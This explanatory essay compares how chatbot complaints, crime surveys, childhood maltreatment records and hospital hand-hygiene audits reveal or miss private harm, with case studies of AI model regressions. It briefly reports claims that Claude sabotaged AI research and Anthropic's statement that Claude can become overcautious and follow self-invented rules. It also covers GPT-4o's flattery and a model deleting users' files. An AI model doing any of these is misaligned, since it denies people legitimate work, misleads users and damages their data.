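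Anthropic's privacy controls made the bugs harder to investigate. They protect people who confide in a chatbot by limiting when engineers can look at conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. User reports therefore gave engineers examples to study as well as a warning. After engineers had found the compiler fault in one model, Haiku 3.5, user reports about another, Opus 3, led them to reverse the change there as well. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations. It also said that it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems and build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

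Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code the following spring. Programmers use Claude Code to have a model read, write and edit software, often in sessions lasting hours. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three product changes made in 2026.

| Change | Introduced | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten delays | 4 March | Users found the tool less intelligent | 7 April |
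| Deleted old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour; a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn | 26 March | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices; probably also usage limits that ran out early | 10 April |
| Told the model to keep its messages short | 16 April | Lower coding quality | 20 April |

Anthropic's tests had already shown that the reduced effort setting slightly lowered intelligence in exchange for much shorter delays. The company considered this a good trade-off and told users about it in a message inside the product. Many users disagreed. Their complaints showed that Anthropic had misjudged what its customers wanted, which no benchmark could have determined.

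The deletion bug was a more ordinary failure of testing. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the employees who used the tool. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

The instruction to write short messages had shown no problems in several weeks of internal testing. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3 per cent drop for both models that Anthropic tested.

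A drop that small is hard to find even when someone is looking for it. Suppose it means that a model which used to complete 70 per cent of its tasks now completes 67 per cent. If a tester gives each version n separate tasks, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a chance gap between the two scores, is roughly

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n).

Each version would have to attempt about 1,900 tasks for a gap of 3 percentage points to be twice the standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. Giving both versions the same tasks would lower that number. Even so, a suite of a few hundred tasks could easily miss the drop, while a programmer who uses the tool all day might notice that something had changed.

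Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and published its explanation on 23 April, about seven weeks after the first change. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and that some users felt "gaslit". Anthropic told Nolan it had fully documented the causes. It has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version, run broad tests on every change to the system prompt, and release risky changes gradually.

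Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 files of Claude Code sessions and published her findings on 2 April. According to VentureBeat, her main claims were that Claude had been reasoning less since February, that it stopped too early more often, and that it increasingly edited code before studying it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked her but disputed her main conclusion. He said that a February update had hidden some of Claude's reasoning without reducing it, which would have affected any attempt to measure the reasoning from the logs.

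InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the causes Anthropic later gave, although the company did not confirm every claim. The decline she described started before 4 March, the date of the earliest change in Anthropic's account. Cherny had mentioned a change on 9 February to how the model decides how much to think, but the published explanation leaves it out. So Laurenzo was right that the tool had got worse, but the evidence doesn't show when the decline began or how much of it she measured correctly.

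The Claude bugs wasted people's time, and paying customers have good reason to complain when a tool stops working. But many people who tried the GPT-4o update enjoyed its replies, and their good ratings helped persuade OpenAI to release it. Martin, too, would probably have given his chatbot a thumbs-up on most evenings, and those ratings would have counted as evidence that it was working well.

The flattery in April 2025 was also sudden, so people could compare the new replies with those of the week before. Complaints are more likely to expose a change for the worse like this one than a fault that was there from the start, such as a model that had always agreed too readily. The version of GPT-4o that did so badly in the long conversation with Lee was the original from 2024, so removing the 2025 update cannot have solved the whole problem.

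### Complaints that were wrong, or that nobody could settle

These episodes are public because the complaints turned out to be at least partly right. A company that investigates a surge of complaints and finds nothing has little reason to write about it, so the published cases are a biased sample. They show that users sometimes complain when there is a fault, but not how often a surge of complaints points to one. Estimating that would require a list of every surge, including those where no fault was found. Three confirmed cases out of four surges would make complaints a much more reliable sign of a fault than three out of forty.

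The best-known early dispute was about GPT-4 in 2023. Many enthusiasts were convinced that the model was getting worse, and some believed that OpenAI had weakened it to save money, which the company denied. A team that included James Zou of Stanford University then compared the March and June versions. The June version did much worse at a task that involved checking whether a number was prime, and journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

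*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an analysis written during the dispute, points out that all 500 numbers in that task were prime. In its own test of 500 numbers that were not prime, much of the apparent decline disappeared. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime", so a test made only of primes favored the March version. In the coding task, the June version added ordinary text around its programs. The researchers who had reported the decline counted this as a failure because the output would no longer run as it stood, and did not check whether the code was correct.

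This analysis found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any abilities, but it did not conclude that users had imagined everything. A company can change a model's behaviour through further training while leaving its abilities mostly intact, and a person whose carefully worded prompts stop working will see that as a decline. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. The programmer Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of the flaws. He also criticised OpenAI for changing its models without proper release notes, and their absence made his own explanation hard to check too.

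Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) provide better evidence for that explanation in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models, and choose the better one, a tie or "both are bad". They kept only pairs of models with fixed versions, which left 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

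Harder questions explain little of the rise. It barely shrank when the researchers allowed for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and it also appeared on easy English prompts. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, since voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end of 2024 as at the start.

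Chen and colleagues examined 18 frequently judged models on Chatbot Arena and found that 17 received significantly more rejections over time, although none of the models had changed. Falling ratings therefore don't prove that a model has got worse. The data stop in August 2024 and cannot show whether people had raised their standards or were just looking more closely. The result also may not apply to written complaints, because Chatbot Arena's visitors are unusually interested in comparing models and clicking "both are bad" takes less effort than writing a complaint.

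A developer can correct for this by keeping some old, unchanged models in use and tracking their ratings. When the researchers subtracted the trend in votes on other fixed models, the average monthly rise for each model fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. If ratings of a current product fall much faster than ratings of the unchanged models, rising expectations probably don't fully explain the drop.

Rising expectations can also be used as an excuse to dismiss users' complaints. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported the theory that Claude Code's users were merely getting used to something that had once felt magical. A week later, Anthropic published its list of three faulty changes. Both explanations may have been partly true, because users can come to expect more of a product even as it gets worse.

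People can also use poor evidence to support a complaint that is largely correct. On 12 April 2026, two days after Anthropic had fixed the deletion bug in Claude Code, the company BridgeMind announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent on its benchmark, and the claim spread widely as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. According to VentureBeat, the researcher Paul Calcraft noticed that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had fallen only from 87.6 to 85.4 per cent, which could easily have been chance. Dismissing all the complaints because of this mistake would have meant overlooking a real fault in Claude Code.

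OpenAI has published one inquiry that found several small faults but no major one. Complaints about Codex had increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025, but neither the team's own use nor its main product statistics showed a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved all its employees onto the public version, examined more than 100 reports a day, and tested different versions and types of hardware. The team found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and that Codex lost accuracy when it repeatedly summarised a long session to save space. Another bug made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions.

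Users were also connecting Codex to more outside tools than before, and OpenAI's tests suggested that it worked best with simpler set-ups. Many people complained that tasks were taking longer, although the system's overall response times had improved. OpenAI attributed the complaints to a mixture of small faults and changes in use, rather than to one large fault.

OpenAI's inquiry was thorough, but the programmer Fitch writes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that a fault introduced by a release on 1 October 2025 was still there after it ended. When Codex started other programs, it gave them different settings from those on the user's machine, and they could fall back to another way of working without showing an error. According to Fitch, the problem appeared only in public releases and on certain set-ups. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI published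 its findings. This is his own account, and the fault cannot explain complaints from September. But it may explain some of the later reports of slowness, which had looked unfounded when the team checked its averages.

Users usually can't settle such arguments because they can't see what has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer models through an API and found that none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model being served was the one described in its safety documents. Outsiders can at least test for changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly asks a model for a single token and tracks the probabilities it assigns. The method costs little and can detect even one small step of further training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in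 LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's written output.

Either method could show that a model had changed, but not that it had become worse. Both also monitor the API, and Anthropic says the Claude Code changes of 2026 did not affect the API. An outsider monitoring the API throughout March and April would have found nothing wrong, and might have concluded that the complaints were groundless.

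Some disputes are about a company's intentions, which are even harder to check. Realtid's *Användare hävdar att Claude försöker sabotera*, a Swedish news report from late November 2026, covers claims that Claude deliberately sabotages AI research. Anthropic denies training it to do so, but says that it limited certain research abilities in version 5.2 of its Fable model, and that Claude can become overcautious and keep following rules it has made up during a long task. Users may have noticed a real restriction and misread the reason for it. People similarly suspected Anthropic of rationing computing power for Claude Code. Anthropic blames specific technical mistakes and denies degrading its models to cope with demand, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

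A complaint is much more useful when it describes something an engineer can check. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux confirmed a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company found that this usually happened when people had given the model full access to their computers without the usual protections and it confused a temporary folder with their home folder. A few reports were enough because each one involved missing files and a sequence of commands. Anthropic likewise says that people who sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples helped it find the faults in Claude Code. Martin could send his chatbot's developer ninety evenings of conversation, but an engineer who replayed any one of them would probably see the model working normally.

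## How much do outside observers miss of harm done in private?

To measure what an observer misses, researchers need a second source of information about the same harm. Few such comparisons exist yet for chatbots, but researchers have made them for police, child protection workers and hospital auditors. These observers often missed half the cases or more. How much they missed depended heavily on the kind of harm, and the people affected sometimes left out as much as the observers missed.

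### Crimes that never reach the police

The US government counts crime in two ways. The FBI collects police records, while the Census Bureau interviews a large sample of households for the National Crime Victimization Survey. Interviewers ask people aged 12 or over about crimes they suffered in the previous six months, and whether the police found out. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates from these interviews that people suffered about 6.7 million violent crimes that year, and that the police learned of 47.9 per cent of them.

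| Offence | Police found out, 2023 (%) | Police found out, 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 44.7 | 47.9 |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46.0 | 23.6 |
| Robbery | 42.4 | 73.4 |
| Violence by a stranger | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Domestic violence (by a partner, former partner or relative) | 47.7 | 64.5 |
| Violence by a partner or former partner | 47.2 | 60.8 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72.4 | 75.0 |
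| Other household theft | 24.8 | 25.4 |

Some of these figures changed too much in one year for changes in people's habits to be the only cause. In 2024 half of the sample received a new questionnaire, and the published figures come from the other half, which contained 109,341 people. About 0.14 per cent of the population suffered a rape or sexual assault that year, which would be only about 150 people in that half. The falls and rises for rape, robbery and domestic violence were all statistically significant, but the figure of 23.6 per cent remains uncertain.

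In both years, the police seem to have heard about violence at home at least as often as about violence by strangers. This may be partly because another member of the household or a school official can call them instead of the victim.

The percentages may also make the police look better informed than they are, because the survey covers only crimes that people will describe to an interviewer. A woman who is afraid to call the police may be just as afraid to talk to an interviewer while her partner is in the next room. Suppose that partners commit 100 assaults and the police hear about 40. If the victims tell interviewers about all 40 but only 26 of the other 60, the survey finds 66 assaults. The share reported to the police then appears to be 40/66, or 61 per cent, when it is really 40 per cent.

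Interviewers try to draw out such crimes by starting with short cues instead of asking whether the person was a victim of crime. They ask about grabbing, choking, thrown bottles and face-to-face threats, and about attacks at home, work or school. They add, "Please mention it even if you are not certain it was a crime." A separate question asks about unwanted sexual activity with a stranger, a casual acquaintance or someone the person knows well. Tapp and Coen explain that the cues help people recall incidents they don't immediately think of as crimes, such as those committed by relatives.

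Anyone who answers yes then answers a longer form about what happened, and analysts use those answers to classify the offence. This reduces the need for victims to know the legal category, but doesn't remove it. To count as a victim of rape, for instance, a person still has to choose that word from a list of kinds of attack or injury.

People have told interviewers why they did not go to the police. Some feared reprisals or did not want to get the offender into trouble. Others thought the police would not help, or that the matter was personal or too trivial to report.

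The survey has gaps too. It leaves out homicide, because the victims cannot be interviewed, as well as children under 12, homeless people, and people in prisons and hospitals. In 2024, 60 per cent of eligible households took part, and 81 per cent of eligible people in those households gave an interview, so interviewers reached about half of the people they were looking for. Statisticians can give more weight to groups that respond less, such as young men, but this won't help if people in violent homes are less likely to answer than similar people in safe ones. The share of households taking part fell to 53 per cent in 2025, according to CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year*.

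The wording of the questions can change the result too. Tapp and Coen estimate 97.6 property crimes per 1,000 households in 2024. The Good Men Project's *Violent, Property Crime Victimization Rates Fell in 2025, Federal Data Shows* gives 138.0 for the same year, probably from the half of the sample that answered the new questionnaire. The new questions are shorter and more specific. They also seem to cover vandalism, which would explain some of the difference, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics warns against comparing the two versions directly. Neither survey is a complete list of crimes against which to judge the police.

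Remrey and Tinney (2026), in *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024*, compare the survey with police records. They exclude simple assault, the least serious kind of violence, to make the two sources more comparable. For 2024, the survey shows 8.9 serious violent crimes per 1,000 people, and victims said the police knew about 5.3 of those. The police recorded 3.7 per 1,000, even though their figure also includes homicides and attacks on people the survey doesn't cover.

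Officers may have failed to record some of the missing crimes, or recorded them as something less serious, and some victims may have been wrong about what the police knew. But in 2020 the police recorded more crimes than victims said the police knew about, 3.8 per 1,000 people compared with 2.8. The two sources differ in too many ways for the gap between them to be a simple measure of lost cases.

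The survey and the police data also disagree about change over time. Between 2021 and 2022, the rate rose from 5.6 to 9.8 in the survey but only from 3.8 to 4.0 in the police data. In 2025, according to CBS News, aggravated assault fell by 31 per cent in the survey and 7.2 per cent in the police data. Analysts could multiply the police figures by a constant to get the true total only if the police always heard about the same fraction of crimes. In 2022, that method would have missed most of the rise in the survey.

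### Childhood records and adults' memories

In the crime survey, the same person supplies both the number of crimes and the number that the police knew about. Research on childhood maltreatment can instead compare separate sources about one person. *Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment* (Baldwin, Reuben and colleagues, 2019) combined studies that had collected information about people in childhood and later asked them about it, mostly in adulthood. The early information came from child protection files, parents, teachers and sometimes the children themselves.

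Across the seven studies that used a broad definition of maltreatment, an average of 52 per cent of people with an early record of maltreatment did not mention it when researchers asked them later. Among people who did report maltreatment later, an average of 56 per cent had no matching early record. The two sources agreed for 76 per cent of people in these studies, which makes the match look much closer.

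The 76 per cent is misleading because most people have neither a record nor a memory of maltreatment, and each of them counts as an agreement. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. If pₒ is the share of people on whom two sources agree, and pₑ is the share on whom they would agree by luck, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

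Suppose that researchers study 1,000 adults. Childhood records identify 150 of them as maltreated, 150 say that they were maltreated, and 50 people are in both groups. That leaves 750 who are in neither, so the sources agree about 800 people and pₒ is 0.80. If the records and the adults' answers had nothing to do with each other, the expected agreement would be

pₑ = 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745,

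and so

κ = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.22.

The sources agree about four people in five, but two-thirds of the people whom either source identifies are missing from the other.

Across 16 studies with 25,471 participants, Baldwin and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.24). They call this poor agreement and conclude that the two methods identify largely different groups of people.

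Two sources can show low agreement even when neither contains a false case. In the example above, suppose that 450 of the 1,000 people had suffered maltreatment and that each source picked up a third of them, independently of the other and with no false cases. The records would then contain 150 people, 150 people would report maltreatment, and 50 (a third of a third of 450) would appear in both, the same overlap as before. A mixture of missed and mistaken cases could give the same numbers, and kappa cannot distinguish between these explanations.

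The overlap also depends on the type of maltreatment.

| Type | Share of people with an early record who later reported it (%) | Share of people who later reported it who had an early record (%) | Raw agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any maltreatment | 48 | 44 | 76 |
| Sexual abuse | 45 | 25 | 86 |
| Physical abuse | 38 | 42 | 75 |
| Emotional abuse | 37 | 15 | 76 |
| Neglect | 23 | 18 | 84 |

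Neglect has one of the highest figures for raw agreement but the smallest overlap in the first column. The early observers did worst with emotional abuse. Only 15 per cent of the adults who reported it had a matching record, although this figure comes from four studies with widely varying results, and its confidence interval is 4 to 33 per cent.

Coleman, Baldwin and colleagues (2024) review possible reasons for the mismatch between records made during childhood and adults' later accounts in *Why do prospective and retrospective measures of maltreatment differ?* An entry in a child protection file is likely to be right, because officials investigate before they confirm a case. But only a small minority of maltreated children ever come to the attention of professionals, and officials use a stricter definition than researchers do, since their finding may bring in social workers or the police.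 Parents often don't know what has happened to their children. The two sources also sometimes cover different years, as in one study that compared records up to age seven with adults' accounts of maltreatment up to age 16.

Adults' accounts are also flawed. People remember very little from before the age of three, and those who grew up in violent homes may regard what happened to them as normal. People also change their answers. In one study, researchers asked 7,466 adults about bad childhood experiences twice, 12 years apart, and 39 per cent gave inconsistent accounts. In an online survey about sexual abuse by people outside the family, 29.5 per cent gave a different answer within about six weeks, and the kappa between the two sets of answers was 0.39. This inconsistency makes a kappa of 0.19 between adults and officials less surprising.

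Mental illness is more common among adults who report childhood maltreatment, whether or not a record supports them. Coleman and colleagues describe the extra risk as minimal among people who have a record of maltreatment but do not report any. This could mean that the records include many events that did little lasting damage and omit many that did a lot. It could also mean that depression makes people more likely to remember their childhood as abusive, because low mood brings unhappy memories to mind more easily. The association alone does not show which source is more accurate.

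Better interviewing may close some of the gap. *Agreement between retrospective and prospective assessments of childhood abuse revisited* (Nivison, Filetti and colleagues, 2024) used data from a Minnesota study that had documented abuse from birth to age 17 and a half. It compared those records with interviews rather than questionnaires, using the Adult Attachment Interview, a long conversation about early relationships with caregivers, which participants had given at 19 and 26. The kappa between interviews and records was 0.56, almost three times the average that Baldwin and colleagues had found. But this was a single sample, and researchers had followed the participants' childhoods unusually closely, so both the records and the interviews were probably better than usual.

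### A pattern seen one act at a time

A woman's colleagues may see her partner collect her from work every day and think he is devoted to her. They don't know that he keeps her bank card, reads her messages and refuses to speak for days after she visits her mother, or that she has stopped seeing her friends to avoid trouble. Researchers on domestic abuse call this coercive control, a pattern of behaviour in which one partner takes over the other's daily life, with or without physical violence. Her colleagues are right about what they saw, but it gives them no reason to worry because a lift home is harmless in most couples.

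Some made-up numbers show how little one act can tell an observer. Suppose that 1 relationship in 20 is controlling. In those relationships, one partner demands to know where the other has been on 90 per cent of evenings, and in other relationships on 30 per cent. A dinner guest who hears the question once has seen something three times as likely in a controlling relationship as in an ordinary one. The odds that this relationship is controlling rise from 1:19 to 3:19, or about 14 per cent. If the guest came on five evenings and heard it every time, the odds would be

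3⁵ : 19 = 243 : 19,

or about 93 per cent. This assumes that the evenings are independent, which exaggerates the effect, because some harmless people ask the same question every night. But the woman has hundreds of evenings to go on, and she also knows what happens when she refuses to answer.

Counting incidents doesn't capture such a pattern well, even when the victim describes it. When crimes happen so often that the victim can no longer tell them apart, the crime survey's interviewer asks how many there were but takes details only of the most recent. Tapp and Coen then count at most ten, so that a few very high numbers don't distort the national rate. If a woman's partner hit her every week for six months, they would count ten assaults instead of 26, and the survey would have details only of the last one. Such series made up 4.0 per cent of violent crimes in 2024.

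Violence by partners also seems to be repeated more often than violence by strangers. Tapp and Coen estimate that 416,580 people suffered 782,900 violent crimes by partners or former partners in 2024, or about 1.9 each. The average for violent crimes by strangers was about 1.4. Both averages would probably be higher without the limit of ten.

A partner who never hits or threatens anyone would not appear in these figures. The survey does not count controlling someone's money and friendships as a violent crime, and the detailed form does not ask whether an offender used psychological coercion to obtain sex, although one of the opening questions mentions it. Researchers could also interview the partner, but he may hide what he did or sincerely think of it as looking after her.

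A support worker who hears the whole history can recognise a pattern of abuse more easily than an officer who attends one call. But victims received help from a support organisation after only about 22 per cent of violent crimes by partners in 2024.

### People behave differently when someone is watching

Putting an observer in the room to see private conduct can change that conduct, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. Hospitals have found this when they use observers to check whether staff clean their hands.

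*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes a four-year study in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. Researchers fitted two rooms with infrared sensors that detected when staff should have cleaned their hands and whether they did. During one phase, human observers also watched. The observers recorded that staff cleaned their hands on 64.7 per cent of 484 occasions, and the sensors recorded 70.6 per cent of 490. When the sensors ran around the clock with no observer present, they recorded a rate of 40.3 per cent over 26,421 occasions.

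The human observers' counts had roughly matched the sensors' when both were recording, so careless counting can't explain most of the fall. The observers would have reported that staff failed to clean their hands about 35 times in 100, when the usual number was closer to 60. Some of the difference may have other causes, because the unobserved hours included nights, when there may be fewer staff and different work, and the researchers had by then upgraded the electronic system. With only two rooms, a few people's habits could also have greatly affected the results.

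The effect of observation varies in size between hospitals. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* mentions a study in which adherence was three times as high under direct observation. The review suggests that the effect is larger when staff have many opportunities to clean their hands during the observation, when they rarely do it otherwise, and when it is easy to do.

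Hospitals have tried to hide their observers, with limited success. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, one staff auditor described a nurse getting up to warn colleagues in another room as soon as the auditors arrived. Some hospitals used students whom nobody on the ward knew, but staff worked out what they were doing after about a month. Clinical staff also complained that auditors often couldn't see them cleaning their hands, so an audit can make a ward look worse than it is as well as better.

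Sensors avoid the first problem but usually record less about what is going on. A trained observer can check all five of the moments in patient care when staff should clean their hands, but a dispenser's count of uses doesn't show whether staff should have used it more. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, a study that used Wi-Fi dispensers in an intensive care unit, had to estimate the number of necessary cleanings from a standard patient, although real patients needed very different amounts of care.

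### Which harms outsiders miss

Outsiders miss the least when a harm is a distinct event that leaves evidence and someone has a reason to tell them about it. The police hear about three-quarters of motor vehicle thefts but only a quarter of other thefts from households. A car is expensive and easy to identify, and its owner usually needs a police report to make an insurance claim. The police also hear about roughly three-quarters of violent crimes that involve a gun.

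In 2024 the police learned of 22 per cent of violent crimes against people aged 12 to 17, compared with 58 per cent for victims aged 65 or over. Teenagers may tell a parent or teacher instead, or may not think a fight worth reporting, so the difference doesn't prove that the police are missing the most serious cases. But a police force that relied on its own files would badly underestimate the danger to teenagers.

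Emotional abuse and neglect are hard for outsiders to see for another reason. Neglect is largely a failure to do things, such as feed a child or take her to a doctor, so a neighbour may have no event to witness. A teacher could notice that one child is always hungry, but she would need to see the child regularly and rule out innocent explanations.

Medicine has a similar division even when nobody is hiding anything. During chemotherapy, a doctor can see a rash and measure a fever, and a blood test can show a dangerous fall in white cells that the patient doesn't feel. But only the patient can feel her nausea or exhaustion. The doctor's notes about those depend on whether he asks, what she remembers at the appointment, and whether she thinks they're worth mentioning. A diary she kept herself would be a better record of her exhaustion.

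Outsiders can also have evidence of harm that the people affected don't report. About half of the people whose childhood records showed maltreatment did not mention it as adults, and anyone maltreated only as a baby would be unlikely to remember it. Using adults' own accounts instead of official records would have added many new cases but missed many of the recorded ones.

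## When do the people harmed know more than observers, and when less?

Most people are confident that they know themselves better than anyone else does, but they can easily name a friend who lacks that self-knowledge. Psychologists have tested both intuitions by comparing how people describe themselves, how their friends describe them, and how they behave. Philosophers have also debated whether people who suffer an injustice understand it better than people who don't.

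### What friends can see and what they can't

*Who Knows What About a Person* (Vazire, 2010) proposes the self–other knowledge asymmetry model. It predicts that people judge their own traits better than others do when those traits are hard to observe, such as anxiety, which people feel but can hide from their friends. Others should be better at judging traits that are very desirable or undesirable, such as intelligence, because people have a lot at stake in being clever and find it hard to judge their own intelligence fairly.

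To test the model, Vazire asked 165 volunteers to rate their own personalities, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) describes the tasks she used to get a measure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The volunteers took an IQ test and joined a leaderless group discussion, so that researchers could see who took charge. They also gave a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, in a cramped room in front of a stern experimenter. Coders then watched the videos for signs of anxiety, such as nervous movements of the hands and mouth.

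Vazire reports in the essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010) that volunteers rated their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, but the friends were more accurate about the volunteers' intelligence and creativity. The two groups were equally accurate about talkativeness and assertiveness. The test of anxiety relied on visible signs, which should have helped the friends, so the volunteers' advantage there is probably real.

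The friends were more accurate even though they were too kind. Suppose three people score 100, 110 and 120 on an IQ test, and their friends guess 120, 130 and 140. Every guess is 20 points too high, but the order is right. If the three guess their own scores as 115, 105 and 110, they are closer on average, but the lowest scorer has rated herself highest. Vazire describes this kind of pattern in *Knowing Others and Being Known*. Friends and relatives rated everyone too highly but could tell who was cleverer, while people's ratings of themselves on such traits had almost no relationship to reality.

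An earlier study, Vazire and Mehl's *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, compared people's ratings of themselves, and ratings by people close to them, with recordings of their daily lives. Participants wore a recorder that switched itself on and off for four days. The two kinds of rating were about equally accurate overall, but participants knew better how much they argued, and the people close to them knew better how often the participants went to class. The model doesn't obviously explain the result for arguing, since anyone in the room can hear an argument.

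Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested 448 Austrian pupils aged about 14 or 18 on six abilities, and asked each pupil and two classmates to rate the pupil's abilities. Consistent with the model, pupils had some insight into how well they managed their own emotions, while their classmates had little, although the test of this skill was not very reliable. Both pupils and classmates could judge creativity, whereas Vazire had found that friends judged it better than people judged their own. Neither group could judge spatial ability at age 14.

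All this research is about lasting traits, so it is only a rough guide to who can recognise a harm. It suggests that Martin knows better than his sister how lonely he felt on a particular night. She may be the better judge of whether he has become unfair to people, because that would be unflattering for him to believe.

### Does being harmed bring knowledge?

Standpoint theory is a set of ideas about how people's place in society affects what they can know. Wylie and Sismondo (2015), in *Standpoint Theory, in Science*, say its distinctive claim is an "inversion" in which people whom society oppresses and often ignores may be better placed to understand social relations than people with more power. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the idea to Hegel and Marx. In 1983 the political theorist Nancy Hartsock adapted Marx's account of workers to the position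 of women. A live-in housekeeper, for example, has to learn her employer's moods and habits, while her employer can manage without knowing anything about her life.

Standpoint theorists generally defend a weak version of their theory, in which suffering a harm gives a person evidence that others lack and a reason to look for more, but she still has to work out what it means. *Standpoint Then and Now*, a survey of the field, explains that on one reading a standpoint is a set of beliefs and skills that help a group to understand and improve its situation. People don't acquire these just by belonging to the group. The strong version, in which suffering a harm is enough to give a person knowledge of it, is hard to believe, since two victims of the same employer can disagree about what he did wrong.

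The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò gives an example that fits the weak version well in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River. A month later, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad. The state's environmental department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. It later produced a report that kept the measured lead within federal limits by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents worked with outside scientists and gave their neighbours sampling kits, and laboratory tests showed that the department was wrong.

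The residents noticed the problem early because they were drinking the water, and they kept investigating because their children were drinking it too. They could sense that something was wrong with the water, but lead in water has no colour or smell, so they needed a laboratory test to find out that it was there. A family whose water looked clear might also have been drinking lead without noticing anything to report.

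Táíwò supports standpoint theory but criticises a common way of applying it, which is to defer to whichever member of an affected group is present. Helen, a journalist, once offered him a story because he is Black and she isn't. The story was about a poor neighbourhood, and neither of them had grown up in one like it. Táíwò, a professor whose parents had entered the United States as skilled workers, thought that if he had grown up there, he and Helen would probably never have been on the phone. The advantages that bring people into influential discussions also make them less typical of the group they are supposed to represent.

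Hearing from an untypical member of a group may be better than hearing from nobody. Táíwò agrees that deference is often an improvement on what came before, but he objects to treating the choice of who is invited as fixed. He would rather people did as the residents of Flint did and brought those affected together with others who had the equipment to test their claims. A chatbot company that invited former users to advise it on psychological harm would probably hear from untypical ones, who had recovered, could explain themselves well and had time to attend.

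He also doubts that suffering teaches people much, calling pain "a poor teacher" because it tends to make them short-sighted and self-absorbed. Defenders of the weak version can accept this. Táíwò cites the philosopher Briana Toole, who argues that social position only puts people in a position to know, and that they gain the knowledge through deliberate effort, such as meeting others to compare experiences.

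If knowledge takes effort, people outside the group may be able to acquire it too. Tilton (2024) argues in *That's Above My Paygrade* that standpoint theorists should accept this, so that men, for instance, can achieve feminist standpoints. Tilton warns that otherwise people with power have an excuse for staying ignorant and silent. But then somebody has to decide who has understood, and people in authority may recognise only those who agree with them. A laboratory could settle the argument in Flint, but no such test exists for whether a marriage is controlling or a chatbot has changed someone's character.

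### Disbelief and missing words

A person can understand exactly what happened to her and still fail to convince anyone. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. In one of her examples, from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, Tom Robinson, a Black man on trial in Alabama, truthfully denies raping a white woman. The evidence points to his innocence, but the jurors convict him because their racism keeps them from believing him.

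In this example, the person claiming to be a victim is lying, and the accused man suffers the injustice. Fricker's idea therefore implies that listeners should try to correct for their own prejudices and judge a speaker by the evidence, including evidence about her honesty and whether she was in a position to know, rather than believe everyone who reports a harm.

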